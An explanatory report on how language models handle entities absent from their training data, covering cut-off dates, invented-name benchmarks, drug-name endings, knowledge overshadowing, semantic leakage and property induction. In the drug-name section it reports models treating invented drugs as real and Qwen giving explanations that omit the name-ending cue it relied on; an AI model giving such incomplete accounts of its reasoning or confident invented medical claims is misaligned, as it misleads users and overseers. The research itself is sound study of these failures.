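# How language models answer about things absent from their training data

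## What counts as something a language model has never seen?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting how a given text continues. It learns to do this from a very large collection of writing, its training data. This collection is never complete, because people coin words, found companies and publish programming languages after it closes. Users also ask about things that do not exist. The model usually answers anyway, using what it learned about similar things. This report calls this *borrowing*. It sometimes gives the right answer and sometimes substitutes a familiar feature for the correct one.

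An *unseen entity* is a named thing (a term, an object, an event, a language) that the training data contained nothing about. This definition is hard to apply, partly because many developers keep their training data secret and partly because a name can be new even when the training data covered everything related to it.

### Weights, prompt and cut-off date

Before a model processes a text, software splits it into *tokens*, short strings from a fixed list. A common word is often a single token, and an uncommon one several. Anthropic's product page *Claude Fable 5.1* equates one million tokens with roughly 555,000 words, or about 1.8 tokens a word. An invented word reaches the model as tokens that occurred many times in the training data as parts of other words.

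During training the model receives real text and, at each position, assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training procedure then adjusts the model's *weights*, the billions of numbers that govern its calculations, so that the token which really came next gets a higher probability. For a text of T tokens, the quantity to make small is

L = −(1/T) · Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

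where p is the probability the model gave to the actual token xₜ after seeing the ones before it. The exponential of L is the *perplexity*. A perplexity of 20 means that the model was about as uncertain as if it had to pick among 20 equally likely tokens. Nothing in this formula rewards silence: the probabilities have to add up to one after an unknown name just as they do after a known one. A later stage, post-training, turns the text predictor into an assistant, and Anthropic describes Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the product of both stages. Post-training is where a developer can teach *abstention*, which means declining to answer or saying that one does not know the thing in question.

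An answer can draw on knowledge stored in the model's weights, which researchers call parametric knowledge, and on the prompt, the text that the user supplies along with the question. The model's *prior* is what training leads it to expect before it takes the prompt's information into account.

The prompt influences a model's answer much more when the weights hold nothing relevant. In *FutureBench*, Lai and Huang (2026) asked models about news events, gave them a passage asserting a false answer, and told them to give whichever answer they believed correct. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 adopted the false answer in 42.7 percent of cases for events from before its training data ended and in 92.0 percent for later events. The comparison is rough because the two sets of questions differ in topic and difficulty, but all five models that took both sets adopted the false answer more often for later events.

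Developers publish a date on which the training data ends, the *training cut-off*. Anthropic's *Models overview* gives the date June 2026 for each of the four models at the top of the page. A published date may instead mark the point up to which a model's knowledge is most extensive and reliable. Anthropic's comparison table uses this definition and gives February 2025 for Claude Haiku 4.5, while Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives July 2025 as the end of the same model's training data. An event from April 2025 falls between the two dates, so the data may contain little about it.

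A model's knowledge can thin out long before its declared cut-off, and the model may give a different date again when asked. In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) asked a range of models 1,713 questions about news from 2021 to 2025 and looked for the dates at which answer quality dropped. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the drop came in September 2023, although its declared cut-off was July 2024 and the model itself gave September 2021. Claude Sonnet 4 had two drops, in February 2023 and December 2024, with patchy knowledge between them. *Dated Data* (2024) traces gaps between measured and declared cut-offs to faulty removal of duplicate text and to web crawls whose contents are older than the date on the crawl.

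### An invented language and four kinds of unfamiliar thing

Velk is a programming language that the author of these lines made up as an illustration. It has no compiler, no users and no history. Here is a short Velk program:

```
scores = [70, 85, 90]
print(2 + 3 * 4)
print(scores[1])
```

Velk code looks like Python, one of the most widely used languages, and a model that applies Python's rules to it will predict the output 14 and then 85. The 14 is correct because Velk, like Python, multiplies before it adds. The second output should be 70, because Velk numbers the items of a list from 1, so `scores[1]` is the first item. Python numbers them from 0, which makes `scores[1]` the second item. A model that applied the rules of Lua, a real language that also counts from 1, would have predicted both lines correctly.

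If a user now asks what year Velk was first released, the release dates of Python and Lua don't help, because similar languages don't share release dates. The only proper response is to abstain, since any year would be a *hallucination*, a fluent statement presented as fact without support from the training data or the prompt.

How a model should answer depends on the kind of unfamiliar thing it is asked about, and research papers do not always distinguish between the kinds.

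**The user gives an invented name with no description**, for example by asking only what Velk is. *PHANTOMBENCH* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) tests this case with more than 60,000 invented terms and names, on the principle that any information about a non-existent thing is a hallucination by definition. The rule is less strict in practice, because a response still counts as abstention if it contains a guess based on the parts of the name, a request for context, or a suggestion that the name is a typing error. More questionably, a refusal to give a date also counts, even when it presupposes that the thing exists.

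**An invented name with a description.** The user pastes in a Velk manual that states that lists start at 1. The prompt now contains the needed fact, so an answer of 85 means that the model's prior overrode the manual, rather than that information was missing. The release year is still unanswerable unless the manual gives it.

**Real things newer than the training data** have correct answers, so a researcher can check a model's guesses against them. Otherwise the model is in much the same position as with an invented name, and a description in the prompt helps in the same way. In *Entity Cloze By Date*, Onoe, Zhang and colleagues (2022) measured how much it helps. They took sentences from Wikipedia articles about recent things, blanked out a few words after the name, and computed the model's perplexity on the missing words. In one example, the missing words were "DNA inside the cell", which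 the sentence said mRNA vaccines do not affect or reprogram. They then repeated the test with a one-sentence definition in front. For T5, a Google model of the period, the definition lowered perplexity from 19.43 to 13.60 on things too new for its training data, but only from 13.02 to 11.04 on popular things it had data about. Some of the gain on new things did not come from the definition's content, since a definition of a random other thing also lowered perplexity, to 17.34. With BART and GPT-Neo, the other two models in the study, irrelevant definitions raised perplexity and correct ones again helped most with the new names, which is firmer evidence that the content mattered.

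**A real thing that is merely rare** is not strictly an unseen entity, because the training data mentioned it, perhaps a handful of times. The weights may contain usable information about it, so a model that always abstains will withhold some correct answers. Jung and Gonen count a term as rare if it has at most 15 matches in their reference collection of text, and as common if it has at least 500.

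### How researchers establish absence

Before claiming that a model borrowed an answer, a researcher has to show that the model had no stored answer to repeat. Researchers do this with four methods, all indirect.

The oldest approach is to invent a name. A *pseudoword* is a pronounceable invented word with no meaning. The training data can hardly contain facts about it, but can contain plenty about its parts. Jung and Gonen make their terms by splitting real words and joining the halves, so that *enteric* and *macromolecule* become *entermolecule*. Their other terms include *Clutterine*, *Airsicol*, which sounds like a drug, and *Convulorrhea*, which combines the start of "convulsion" with the end of "diarrhoea". Some of their compounds are close to transparent, such as *levamisole dermatitis*, which joins a real drug to a real skin condition. Such names rule out stored facts but can still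 give hints, so researchers who want to know what a model does without hints have to choose syllables carefully. For example, the ending of VelkScript, as a name for an invented programming language, would suggest JavaScript.

An invented name may also turn out to exist, so Jung and Gonen searched for every candidate in Dolma v1.7, a public collection of more than 2.3 trillion tokens of web pages, books, code and academic papers, and threw out any that appeared there. They used *Infini-gram* (2024), a search tool that counts how often an exact string occurs and can return the documents containing it. Because the tool is case-sensitive, they added up the matches for four ways of writing each name. Finding no matches is strong evidence that a name is new to OLMo-7B, whose developers trained it on Dolma. For the other twenty models in the study, Jung and Gonen had to infer from Dolma what other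 large collections lack. They acknowledge that a real term may be missing from Dolma or may have arisen after 2023, when the collection ends. An exact search will also miss a variant with a hyphen or a different word order. Searching more text reduces the uncertainty, and *Infini-gram mini* (2025) describes an index that makes petabyte-size collections searchable, with a search time that does not grow with the collection, though no search can cover text that a developer has not released.

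Researchers can use dates to identify real things a model has not seen, since training data should not mention anything that came into being after the data ends. Onoe and colleagues took the earliest relevant date for each thing from Wikidata, a public database, and assumed that no earlier text could contain it. That assumption fails for one of their own examples, the RNA vaccine, which they date to 2020 although scientists had written about RNA vaccines for decades. They left out people because a person may become famous many years after birth. One of their three models, GPT-Neo, was trained on a March 2020 copy of Wikipedia, which covers part of the period they treat as unseen.

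The training cut-off is also uncertain. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that the real cut-off may be a few months later than the published one, and that the hidden instructions a developer places before a conversation can reveal newer facts. The safe limit is the model's release date, provided those instructions stay the same. Lai and Huang tested the models directly by asking each question without its passage. The models still correctly answered between 1.3 and 10.0 percent of the questions about events after the cut-off. Some of these answers may be lucky guesses, and some of the facts may be older than the events that prompted the questions. A careful study removes each question that a model can answer without the passage, instead of relying on dates.

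Researchers can avoid uncertainty about what a model has seen by training one on text whose dates they control. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) does this with Polish writing from before 1918, and cites an earlier series of twelve small English models with cut-off years from 2011 to 2022. Researchers can also write the training text themselves, for instance about a made-up taxonomy. Either way, the model has not seen the excluded material, as long as the dating or the writing is sound. However, these models are small, and the Polish base model only continues text, so researchers cannot question it as they would a commercial assistant.

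The companies that make the most capable models do not disclose their training data, so researchers cannot directly check how much of a programming language a model has seen. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026), a test built on deliberately odd languages, estimates this from the number of repositories on the code-hosting site GitHub that are tagged with a language's name. In May 2026 they counted 684,596 for Python, 2,028 for Brainfuck, whose programs consist of eight punctuation marks, and 11 for Shakespeare, whose programs read like a play. Tagging is optional, so the true numbers are higher. Sharma and Chopra expect the ratios to hold, which assumes that enthusiasts for obscure languages tag their work about as often as Python programmers do. Even Shakespeare has some repositories, and the count leaves out tutorials and encyclopaedia articles, so a perfect count could still show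 only that a language is scarce, not that a model has never seen it. They accept that showing that scarcity causes a model's failures would require a synthetic mini-language, with the experimenter controlling how much of it the model sees in training.

### Unfamiliar inputs and changed answers

An input is *out-of-distribution* for a model when it is unlike the model's training data, either in its content or in how inputs relate to correct answers. Because models train on different data, a question can be out-of-distribution for one model but not for its successor.

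The two halves of that definition involve different dangers. If Velk marked its loops with a symbol that no other language uses, the unfamiliar symbol could serve as a warning. The expression `scores[1]` contains no such warning because it is also ordinary Python, and only its correct answer is different in Velk.

Pęzik and colleagues report a similar case outside programming. They asked Meta's Llama 3.1 70B-Instruct whether blood lead levels of 15 micrograms per decilitre in factory workers call for intervention. The European Union had set its limit at that figure in February 2024, a few months after the model's training data probably ended (October 2023, by their measurement). The model answered from older and laxer American thresholds, with no sign of uncertainty. This is one anecdote, and the question named no country, which left some room for an American answer. But lead, blood tests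 and workplace limits are all familiar subjects, so a check for unknown names would not have flagged the question.

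## How does a model pick the known things it borrows from?

A model that has no stored facts about Velk can still use hints in the prompt. The name breaks into familiar tokens, and its form may suggest what kind of thing it is. The question usually implies a category, and the user may add a description or some sample code. Each hint makes some known things more relevant than others, and the answer depends on which of those things has the most influence.

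### From word pieces to a representation of the name

A model processes a prompt in a stack of *layers*. At each token's position, it keeps a *representation*, a long list of numbers that every layer updates. In each layer, *attention* brings in information from earlier positions, and then a *feed-forward network* transforms the representation at each position separately.

The tokens of a name may mean little individually. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (2024) gives the example of "northeastern", which Meta's Llama-2-7B receives as "n", "ort", "he" and "astern". The model has to combine these pieces, mainly at the last one, because each position can draw only on itself and earlier positions, so none before the last has access to the whole word.

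In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) tested whether the representation at a word's last token holds the whole word. They inserted that representation, as a single item, into a new prompt that asked the model to repeat the word. With representations from layers 5 to 7, Llama-2-7B wrote out the full original word in 64 percent of cases. For 22.6 percent of the words, no layer gave a representation that worked. Kaplan and colleagues conclude that the model has a kind of inner lexicon, which lacks some words. An invented name cannot have an entry in such a lexicon, so the model has to process it without one.

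More recent evidence suggests that the model does not look words up at all. In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) took words that have their own token and gave them to the model as two tokens instead. When "poor" was split into "po" and "or", its late-layer representation ended up nearly the same as that of the unsplit word, but this did not happen when "error" was split into "err" and "or". They then copied the output of one component from a successful run into a failed one, a method called *activation patching*, and measured how far the failed run moved towards the successful run's word.

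Llama-2-7B combined the pieces of a word mostly in its second layer. When the two words differed in their first piece, copying that layer's attention output closed 53 percent of the gap. When they differed in their last piece, copying the attention output had almost no effect, but copying the feed-forward output closed 53 percent. Attention therefore carries a signal from the first piece, and the feed-forward network combines it with the last. As Busigin and Pinter increased the feed-forward output from zero to its normal strength, the match with the whole word improved smoothly, without the jump that a look-up should produce. They found that attention and the feed-forward network had the same roles in all twelve models they examined, although the process took more layers in some.

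If assembly is gradual, an invented name also gets a usable representation, similar to those of known words with similar pieces. This is an inference, because Busigin and Pinter could not include rare names, which have no single token to compare against. They leave open whether the same mechanism applies. One of their failures shows that pieces can also cause errors. Given "advanced" as "advance" and "d", Llama-2-7B predicted the continuations "raft" and "iet", apparently reading the "d" as the start of "draft" or "diet".

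Later layers extract facts from the representation of a name that earlier layers build. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) traced this process in GPT-2 and GPT-J with prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by". Early feed-forward networks add many associated facts to the representation at the last token of the name. The relation, here ownership, then passes to the end of the prompt, where attention uses it to extract the matching attribute, Apple. Blocking attention from the end of the prompt to the name, in the middle and upper layers, lowered the probability of the model's answer by up to 60 percent.

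Geva and colleagues used only prompts that the model completed correctly, so their account covers only known subjects. It could naturally extend to unseen names if the same early networks add facts about similar known names. A study of invented drug names comes close to testing this.

### The form of the name

A name can show what kind of thing it refers to even when most of the name is meaningless. A two-word Latin name suggests a species, and the ending *-itis* suggests an inflammation. Drug names are more systematic because the World Health Organization standardises many of their endings. A name ending in *-cillin*, for example, belongs to an antibiotic related to penicillin.

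Mo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *What's in a Name?*, used this system to isolate the effect of the ending. They matched each real drug name, such as ampicillin, with an invented name that kept the ending (*dimicillin*) and a wholly invented one (*dimiglimto*). They asked ten models to choose between the definition that fits the ending, the definitions of two unrelated drugs, and "non-existent drug". A real ending on an invented stem made the models more likely to choose the fitting definition, and this effect was stronger in the larger models than in those with 7 billion parameters. The models tended to treat even *tablecillin*, which is built on an everyday word, as a medicine.

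When models treated an invented drug as real, they often borrowed claims from existing drugs. Mo and colleagues read 70 such free-form answers and could trace at least some claims to an existing drug in 55 of them.

They also measured how far models depend on the ending when the drug is real. Let p be the probability that the model gives to the correct definition, with two letters to show whether the stem and the ending are real (R) or invented (N). The share of the effect that the ending produces alone is

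(p_NR − p_NN) / (p_RR − p_NN)

Suppose a model gives the right definition a probability of 0.90 for ampicillin, 0.75 for dimicillin, which has the same ending, and 0.20 for dimiglimto, which does not. The ending then accounts for 0.55 of the 0.70 difference between ampicillin and dimiglimto, or about 79 percent, so most of the model's apparent knowledge of ampicillin would come from it. In the actual test, the ending was the main source for 206 of 653 real drugs in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and for 120 in OLMo-3-7B-Instruct. OLMo relied on endings somewhat more for drugs that were rarer in its training data, though the correlation was weak (−0.21).

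Borrowing of this kind can also cause errors in answers about real drugs. OLMo relied heavily on the ending of the name "antazoline" and described the drug with the mechanism of naphazoline. The models' explanations seldom mentioned this reliance on endings. When asked to explain its choices for 70 names with invented stems, Qwen picked the definition that fit the ending 41 times but mentioned the ending in only 8 of those answers.

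The effect varies from one ending to the next. Mo and colleagues attached each ending to ten different stems, and in the two models they checked, few endings produced the effect with all ten. When they used activation patching on the same two models, the ending's influence appeared first at the last token of the drug name, roughly in layers 2 to 10, and then at the end of the prompt. Geva and colleagues reported the same order for known subjects, but here the model has nothing to recall about the names.

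A model could handle a familiar word ending by applying a general rule or by comparing the new word with particular words it knows. *Derivational Morphology Reveals Analogical Generalization in Large Language Models* (2024) tested these explanations on a purely linguistic task, turning invented adjectives into nouns. It compared GPT-J's choices with those of a rule-based model and a model that uses analogy with known words, and concluded that analogy plays a larger part than researchers had thought. Whether a model relies on rules or analogy also affects which properties it carries over to an unseen entity.

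### The question, the description and the surrounding sentence

The wording of a question can imply what kind of thing an invented name refers to. "Which version of Velk introduced classes?" implies that Velk is software, while "Which enzyme does Velk block?" implies that it is a drug. Jung and Gonen found that even the most capable models in their study failed to abstain, especially when the prompt presumed that the invented thing existed.

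In their drug experiments, Mo and colleagues put the invented names into patients' questions, such as whether the drug is effective against some condition. Meditron3-7B, a model adapted to medicine, treated nearly every name as a real drug, including those with a meaningless ending. The question and the model's medical training were enough to produce this result without a clue from the ending. The other models were more cautious with such names, so a question that presupposes a drug is real doesn't always lead a model to treat it as real.

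A description in the prompt is a stronger cue because it can state the category outright. *Entity Cloze By Date* (Onoe et al., 2022) is an early measurement of what a description adds. It blanks out words in about 35,000 Wikipedia sentences on 2,106 things that originated between 2017 and 2021. Each blank comes within ten words after the thing's name and is either a noun phrase or an arbitrary run of one to five words. The blanks therefore test loose expectations, such as what a thing might do or affect, as well as the kind of facts a database would list.

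The researchers also replaced the name with "the entity", which left the model with only the surrounding sentence. T5's perplexity rose by 37 percent, from 19.43 to 26.69, on things too new for its training data, and by 40 percent on popular things. An unseen name was thus almost as useful to T5 as a familiar one, probably because many new names contain known words, as "Hurricane Ida" and "Sputnik V COVID-19 vaccine" do. Onoe and colleagues caution that "the entity" also changes the style of a sentence, which may account for part of the increase.

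The one-sentence definitions helped most with the new things. Given the definitions, GPT-Neo no longer did worse on new things than on popular ones (its perplexity was 22.33 and 23.19, respectively), but T5 still did. The two sets contain different kinds of sentences, so small differences between them mean little.

Filling in the blanks remained hard even with the definition, with a perplexity of 22. Some of that uncertainty is unavoidable, since no reader could predict an arbitrary run of words exactly, and the study has no human score for comparison. But the first sentence of a Wikipedia article mostly gives a thing's category and a few facts, so the model has to infer the rest from similar things.

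A developer can also train the description into the weights so that users don't have to supply it. *Can LMs Learn New Entities from Descriptions?* (2023) found that models trained further on descriptions of new things could reproduce the stated facts but had substantially more trouble drawing inferences from them. A model that had learned the sentence "Velk numbers list items from 1" might repeat it on request and still predict 85 for `scores[1]`. The study tested English-language models of that time and calls for tests on larger ones.

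### A formula for combining the cues

A simplified formula describes how these cues work together:

p(attribute | name, context) = Σ p(category | name, context) × p(attribute | category)

The sum runs over the categories the thing might belong to. The first factor is the weight of a category, given the name and the rest of the prompt. The second is how common the attribute is among the known members of that category.

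Take the question of whether Velk numbers its lists from 1. All the figures in this table are invented.

| Category | Weight, given the program alone | Weight, if the user adds that Velk is for statisticians | Chance that lists start at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close relatives of Python | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| Languages for numerical work, such as R and MATLAB | 0.15 | 0.65 | 0.90 |
| Anything else | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.20 |

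With the program alone, the probability that lists start at 1 is 0.80 × 0.02 + 0.15 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.161, so the model will most likely count from 0 and answer 85. With the remark about statisticians, the sum becomes 0.006 + 0.585 + 0.010 = 0.601, and 70 becomes the more likely answer. The remark changes the answer only by shifting weight to a different group of languages, since it contains no information about lists.

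Strictly, the second factor should also depend on the name and the context. The formula leaves them out, which assumes that nothing else in the prompt matters once the category is fixed. This is reasonable for an invented name with no other context, but it fails when the user pastes in a manual stating that lists start at 1, because a stated fact should override the category.

The formula describes how answers shift with the cues, but it is not an established account of what happens inside a model. Using patching, Mo and colleagues showed that information about an ending passes through particular layers. This fits the formula, but it would fit equally well with a model that borrows directly from a few similar names without using a category.

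### When a common association displaces a rarer one

Sometimes a model gives a relevant cue almost no weight. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models*, call this *knowledge overshadowing*. If a prompt contains conditions A and B, then A overshadows B when

p(y | A, B) ≈ p(y | A)

where y is the model's continuation. Adding B hardly changes the prediction. Asked for outstanding female AI scientists, OLMo-7B named Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, who are both men, alongside some women. In the model's training data the researchers counted 431 mentions of the corresponding male combination and none of the female one.

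They then created such imbalances deliberately by training existing models further on made-up facts, with between 10 and 100 examples of a common pattern for each example of a rare one. Afterwards they asked about the rare cases and measured how often the model gave the common pattern's answer, relative to how often it answered the common cases correctly. For the dates of invented events, this rate rose in Llama-2-7B from 45.7 percent at an imbalance of 10 to 1 to 70.5 percent at 100 to 1. For questions containing "not", the rates were higher, at 72.7 and 83.0 percent. The training examples included the correct answers to the rare cases, so false or missing data did not cause the errors.

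The follow-up, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, gives the relationship a mathematical form. The relative error rate R grows with the logarithm of each of three variables:

R(P) = α log(P / P_c), R(L) = β log(L / L_c), R(S) = γ log(S / S_c)

P is the relative popularity, the number of common examples divided by the number of rare ones. L is the relative length, the total number of tokens in the shared and distinguishing words divided by the number in the distinguishing words alone. For example, one model completed "A famous singer in North Korea is" with "Kim Jong Un". The only distinguishing word in that prompt is "singer", so L is 7. S is the number of parameters in the model, and the remaining symbols are constants that the researchers fit to the data. Under this law, each doubling of P adds the same amount to the error rate.

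Zhang and colleagues fitted the law to models they had trained from scratch on random strings of tokens, then used it to predict the error rates of other models after further training on ordinary-language tasks. On average, the predictions were off by 8.0 percent of the actual rate.

The law can hold only over a limited range, because a logarithm grows without bound but an error rate cannot exceed 100 percent. In the 2024 experiments with random strings, Llama-2-7B's error rate had already reached 100 percent at an imbalance of 100 to 1. The effect of model size looks less certain than the effect of imbalance. Within Pythia, a family of models that differ mainly in size, the average error rate in those experiments was 77.3 percent for the smallest model and 82.1 percent for one 17 times larger, with almost no change among the sizes in between.

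The 2025 study has only individual examples for commercial models, whose training data is secret. In one, GPT-4o correctly answered that a dead cat in Schrödinger's box had no chance of being alive when the box was opened. When the prompt listed the contents of the box at greater length, the model answered 50 percent, which is the answer for the living cat in the original thought experiment.

The law does not strictly apply to an unseen entity, because the number of rare examples is zero and P has no finite value. Relative length may still be a problem for Velk. If a prompt has 38 tokens of Python-like code and two tokens that spell the name, L is 20, and a longer program raises it further. If the law did apply, the name would have less influence as the program grew, and the model would read the program as plain Python.

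A method called CoDA uses the comparison behind the definition to reduce overshadowing. It removes words from the prompt X to produce a shortened prompt X′. If the predictions barely change, CoDA treats the removed words as overshadowed and scores each candidate token by log p(y | X) − log p(y | X′), which favours continuations that depend on those words. With Llama-2-7B-chat, this raised accuracy on NQ-Swap, a test of conflicts between stored knowledge and the prompt, from 8.5 to 26.8 percent.

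*ActiShade* (2026) examines overshadowing in systems that answer a complicated question through several rounds of document search. These systems typically use the model's output from one round as the next search query. If the model ignores one condition early on, the next search returns irrelevant documents, and the errors accumulate. *ActiShade* detects ignored conditions by adding random noise to parts of the question. CoDA deletes words instead, which can break the chain of reasoning.

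### When an irrelevant word colours the answer

A model can also make the opposite mistake, letting a word influence its answer when it shouldn't. Gonen, Blevins and colleagues (2024) call this *semantic leakage* in *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?*. In their example, GPT-4o completed "He likes yellow. He works as a" with "school bus driver".

They wrote 109 prompts of this kind and paired each with a control prompt that lacked the irrelevant word. They checked which of the two completions was closer in meaning to that word. Without leakage, each would be closer about half the time. For GPT-4o, the completion of the prompt with the extra word was closer in 70 to 85 percent of cases, depending on the similarity measure, and all 13 models scored well above 50 percent. Llama models tuned to follow instructions leaked more than the untuned versions. On one measure, Llama-3-8B scored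 69.6 percent untuned and 78.1 percent tuned.

Llama-2-70B-chat gave a man called Cedar a friend who lives in a treehouse, and a man called Ocean a friend who lives on a houseboat. The ordinary meaning of each man's name affected what the model said about his friend. An invented name that contains a real word could have the same effect.

An irrelevant word can influence a model's answer even when it describes someone other than the subject of the question. *Guilt by Association* (Chen, West and Gonen, 2026) tested this with prompts such as "Henry likes koalas. Michael's favorite food is". All nine models leaked, and four of them leaked more than when both sentences were about the same man. A preference for yellow may be weak evidence about a person's job, but exaggerating a sensible inference of that kind doesn't explain leakage from a word about someone else.

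A second experiment by Chen and colleagues is closer to the case of an unseen entity, because the prompt gave no usable information about the attribute it asked about. It mentioned "someone" and asked for that person's likely gender. The share of "female" answers rose from 14.2 to 34.8 percent when the person had merely walked past a place such as a cosmetics store, or had similar passing contact with a concept stereotyped as female. Across all the concepts, male and female, passing contact shifted the answers 73 percent as much as direct involvement, such as shopping at the store. Eight of the nine models were small, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and the prompts were very short. The effect of any single word could be weaker in a long document, where many other words also influence the answer.

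Telling a model to ignore a word does not fully remove the word's influence. In *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026), models told to avoid a concept almost never mentioned it, but their text was still closer to it in meaning than text from prompts that didn't mention it. *Am I Blue or Is My Hobby Counting Teardrops?* (2025) reports that emotional tone similarly carried over from irrelevant context, and that prompting could not fix this.

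The evidence on model size is mixed. In the study of emotional tone, larger models in the same family leaked less. *Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026), which tests whether a secret word affects unrelated creative writing, cites earlier work by Smilga that found more semantic leakage in larger models. The two results concern different kinds of leakage, so both may be correct.

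## Which properties carry over from a known thing to a new one?

After a model finds known things similar to the new one, it still has to choose which of their properties to carry over. Velk probably follows Python's order of operations, may not number list items the same way, and cannot share its release year. Psychologists have studied how people make such choices since the 1970s. They use the term *property induction* for extending a property learned about one thing to other things, more strongly the more alike they are. Someone who hears that robins have sesamoid bones will expect sparrows to have them, but will be much less sure about whales.

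Osherson, Wilkie and colleagues, in *Category-based induction* (1990), studied arguments of this form. They call an argument strong to the extent that believing the premise leads a person to believe the conclusion. Experimenters usually choose a property that people know nothing about, so that people can base their answers only on how the animals relate to each other.

*Properties of inductive reasoning* (Heit, 2000) reviews 25 years of such experiments. In one of the earliest, Rips asked people to imagine that every animal of one species on an island had a new disease, and to estimate how many animals of another species had it. Estimates were higher when the two species were similar. For example, if rabbits had the disease, people gave higher estimates for dogs than for bears. Estimates were also higher when the infected species was typical of its group, so people gave higher estimates for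 other birds when blue jays had the disease than when geese did.

There are two main explanations. People may store categories in a hierarchy, so that whatever is true of birds passes down to robins because a robin is a bird. Or they may compare their mental representations of the two animals without storing a hierarchy.

Some results suggest that people use categories to decide which properties carry over. People found it convincing that bees need magnesium because flies do, but less convincing when the experimenters added that orangutans need it too. Osherson and colleagues explain that orangutans make people think of animals instead of insects, and flies are a poor example of animals. Other results suggest that people use similarity. *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models* (Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra, 2024) describes an experiment by Sloman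 in which people extended a new property of birds to robins more readily than to penguins, although they agreed that both are birds. If people relied only on a stored hierarchy of categories, they should extend the property to both equally.

The difference matters for an unseen entity because someone who learns only that an unknown animal is a bird knows its category but has little else to compare.

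### An invented animal in a known category

Misra, Rayz and Ettinger (2022), in *COMPS*, tested whether language models can use such a category. They introduced an invented animal with a sentence such as "A wug is a robin. Therefore, a wug can fly." They then replaced "robin" with "penguin" and compared the probability that a model gave to "can fly" in each case. The model was correct if

log p(can fly | the wug is a robin) > log p(can fly | the wug is a penguin)

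A model that guessed would be correct half the time. A simpler test used the same animals without the wug, comparing "A robin can fly" with "A penguin can fly".

The researchers tested 22 models on 13,888 such pairs. The largest model was GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters. In a harder version, they added a second invented animal as a distraction, such as a dax that is a penguin, and compared the probability that the wug can fly with the probability that the dax can.

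| Test | Average accuracy of the 22 models |
|---|---|
| Known animals only | 67.1% |
| Invented animal in a known category | 68.9% |
| The same, with the distraction placed first | 59.2% |
| The same, with the distraction placed just before the conclusion | 47.2% |

The models did slightly better with the invented animals, even though that task requires an extra step, partly because some successes were spurious. On the pairs that a model got wrong with known animals, it still got 41.3 percent right with the wug. For example, a model might find it more likely that penguins fly than that robins do, yet prefer the flying wug to be a robin, so its correct answer can't have come from knowing which of the two flies. Multiplying the averages suggests that about a fifth of the successes with the wug were of this kind.

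Given the distraction, the larger GPT-type models tended to assign the property to whichever invented animal the prompt had introduced last. GPT-J scored 26.2 points below chance when the dax came in between, even on pairs it got right with known animals. GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, also scored below chance on a small sample. These models had linked words in the prompt to the property without keeping track of which animal was which.

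All these models predate today's assistants and received no instructions or worked examples, which might have helped them. Misra and colleagues had no human scores for comparison, so they could not say whether people would resist the distraction.

Knowing a new thing's category can help a model predict its properties, but it can also mislead. Most birds fly, so a model that knows only that a wug is some kind of bird should expect it to fly. If the prompt says that the wug is a penguin, the model will still predict that it flies unless its information about penguins outweighs the default for birds. Misra and colleagues use this example as an illustration and give no separate score for it, but their results for known things fit this account. The models easily distinguished things with little in common, such as a bear and a bottle, but struggled with similar things, such as when asked whether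 a walrus or a shark is a mammal. The best model's score on similar pairs was 76 percent, only slightly higher than the worst model's 71 percent on random pairs.

### Membership and similarity at the same time

COMPS could not separate the two explanations, because a robin is both a bird and similar to other birds. Rodriguez and colleagues separated them by adding things that resemble members of a category but don't belong to it. By one of their measures, bees are more similar to birds than penguins are.

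Researchers asked four instruction-tuned models, with 2 to 9 billion parameters, questions like "Given that dogs are daxable, is it true that corgis are daxable?", where "daxable" is an invented property. Half of the 4,032 pairs consisted of a category and one of its members, and the other half of a category and a non-member that was either very similar to it or very dissimilar. The researchers measured similarity in two ways, from the contexts in which words occur and from people's choices of the odd one out among three objects.

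The models answered yes for category members and no for non-members in 79 to 90 percent of cases, depending on the model and the set of non-members. When the question switched to a different property, they correctly answered no 83 to 98 percent of the time.

But similarity also had an effect. The probability of "yes" correlated with the human-based measure of similarity at 0.59 to 0.68, and with the text-based measure at 0.26 to 0.42. These correlations could reflect membership instead, since members of a category usually resemble it more than non-members do. But even among members alone, and among non-members alone, the models on average gave "yes" a higher probability when the two things were more alike. For non-members, this probability seldom rose above one half. Membership therefore largely determined the answer, and similarity affected the model's confidence in it.

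Rodriguez and colleagues then looked inside the models with *distributed alignment search*, a form of activation patching. The method searches for the part of a representation that carries one piece of information, in this case whether the second noun is a kind of the first, and copies only that part into another prompt. Copying it from a prompt about birds and robins into one about birds and orchids should change the model's answer from "no" to "yes". The copy worked best at the last token of the second noun, in roughly layer 10 of Mistral-7B and layers 10 to 20 of Gemma-2-9B.

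This part appears to carry more than category membership, because it worked less well for untypical pairs. With the human-based measure, copying gave the expected answer in 80–85 percent of cases on a balanced set, but in 63–67 percent on a set made up only of dissimilar members and similar non-members. With the text-based measure the fall was smaller, from 86–90 percent to 81–85 percent.

Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that the models do not store membership and similarity separately. Some of the drop may have a simpler cause, since a model that already answers the difficult pairs wrongly on its own will probably also do so after copying. Still, a search that rewarded only category membership found a part that was also sensitive to similarity, so neither membership nor similarity is a sufficient explanation for these models. The same may be true of people. Sloman's experiments did not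 include non-members such as bees, so they could not show whether membership limits how far people extend a property.

### Why a network learns the default before the exception

*A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) explains how a network could acquire both at once. The paper studies a simple network that receives the name of a thing and predicts its properties. The network has two layers of weights and only multiplies and adds, so the whole course of its learning can be calculated.

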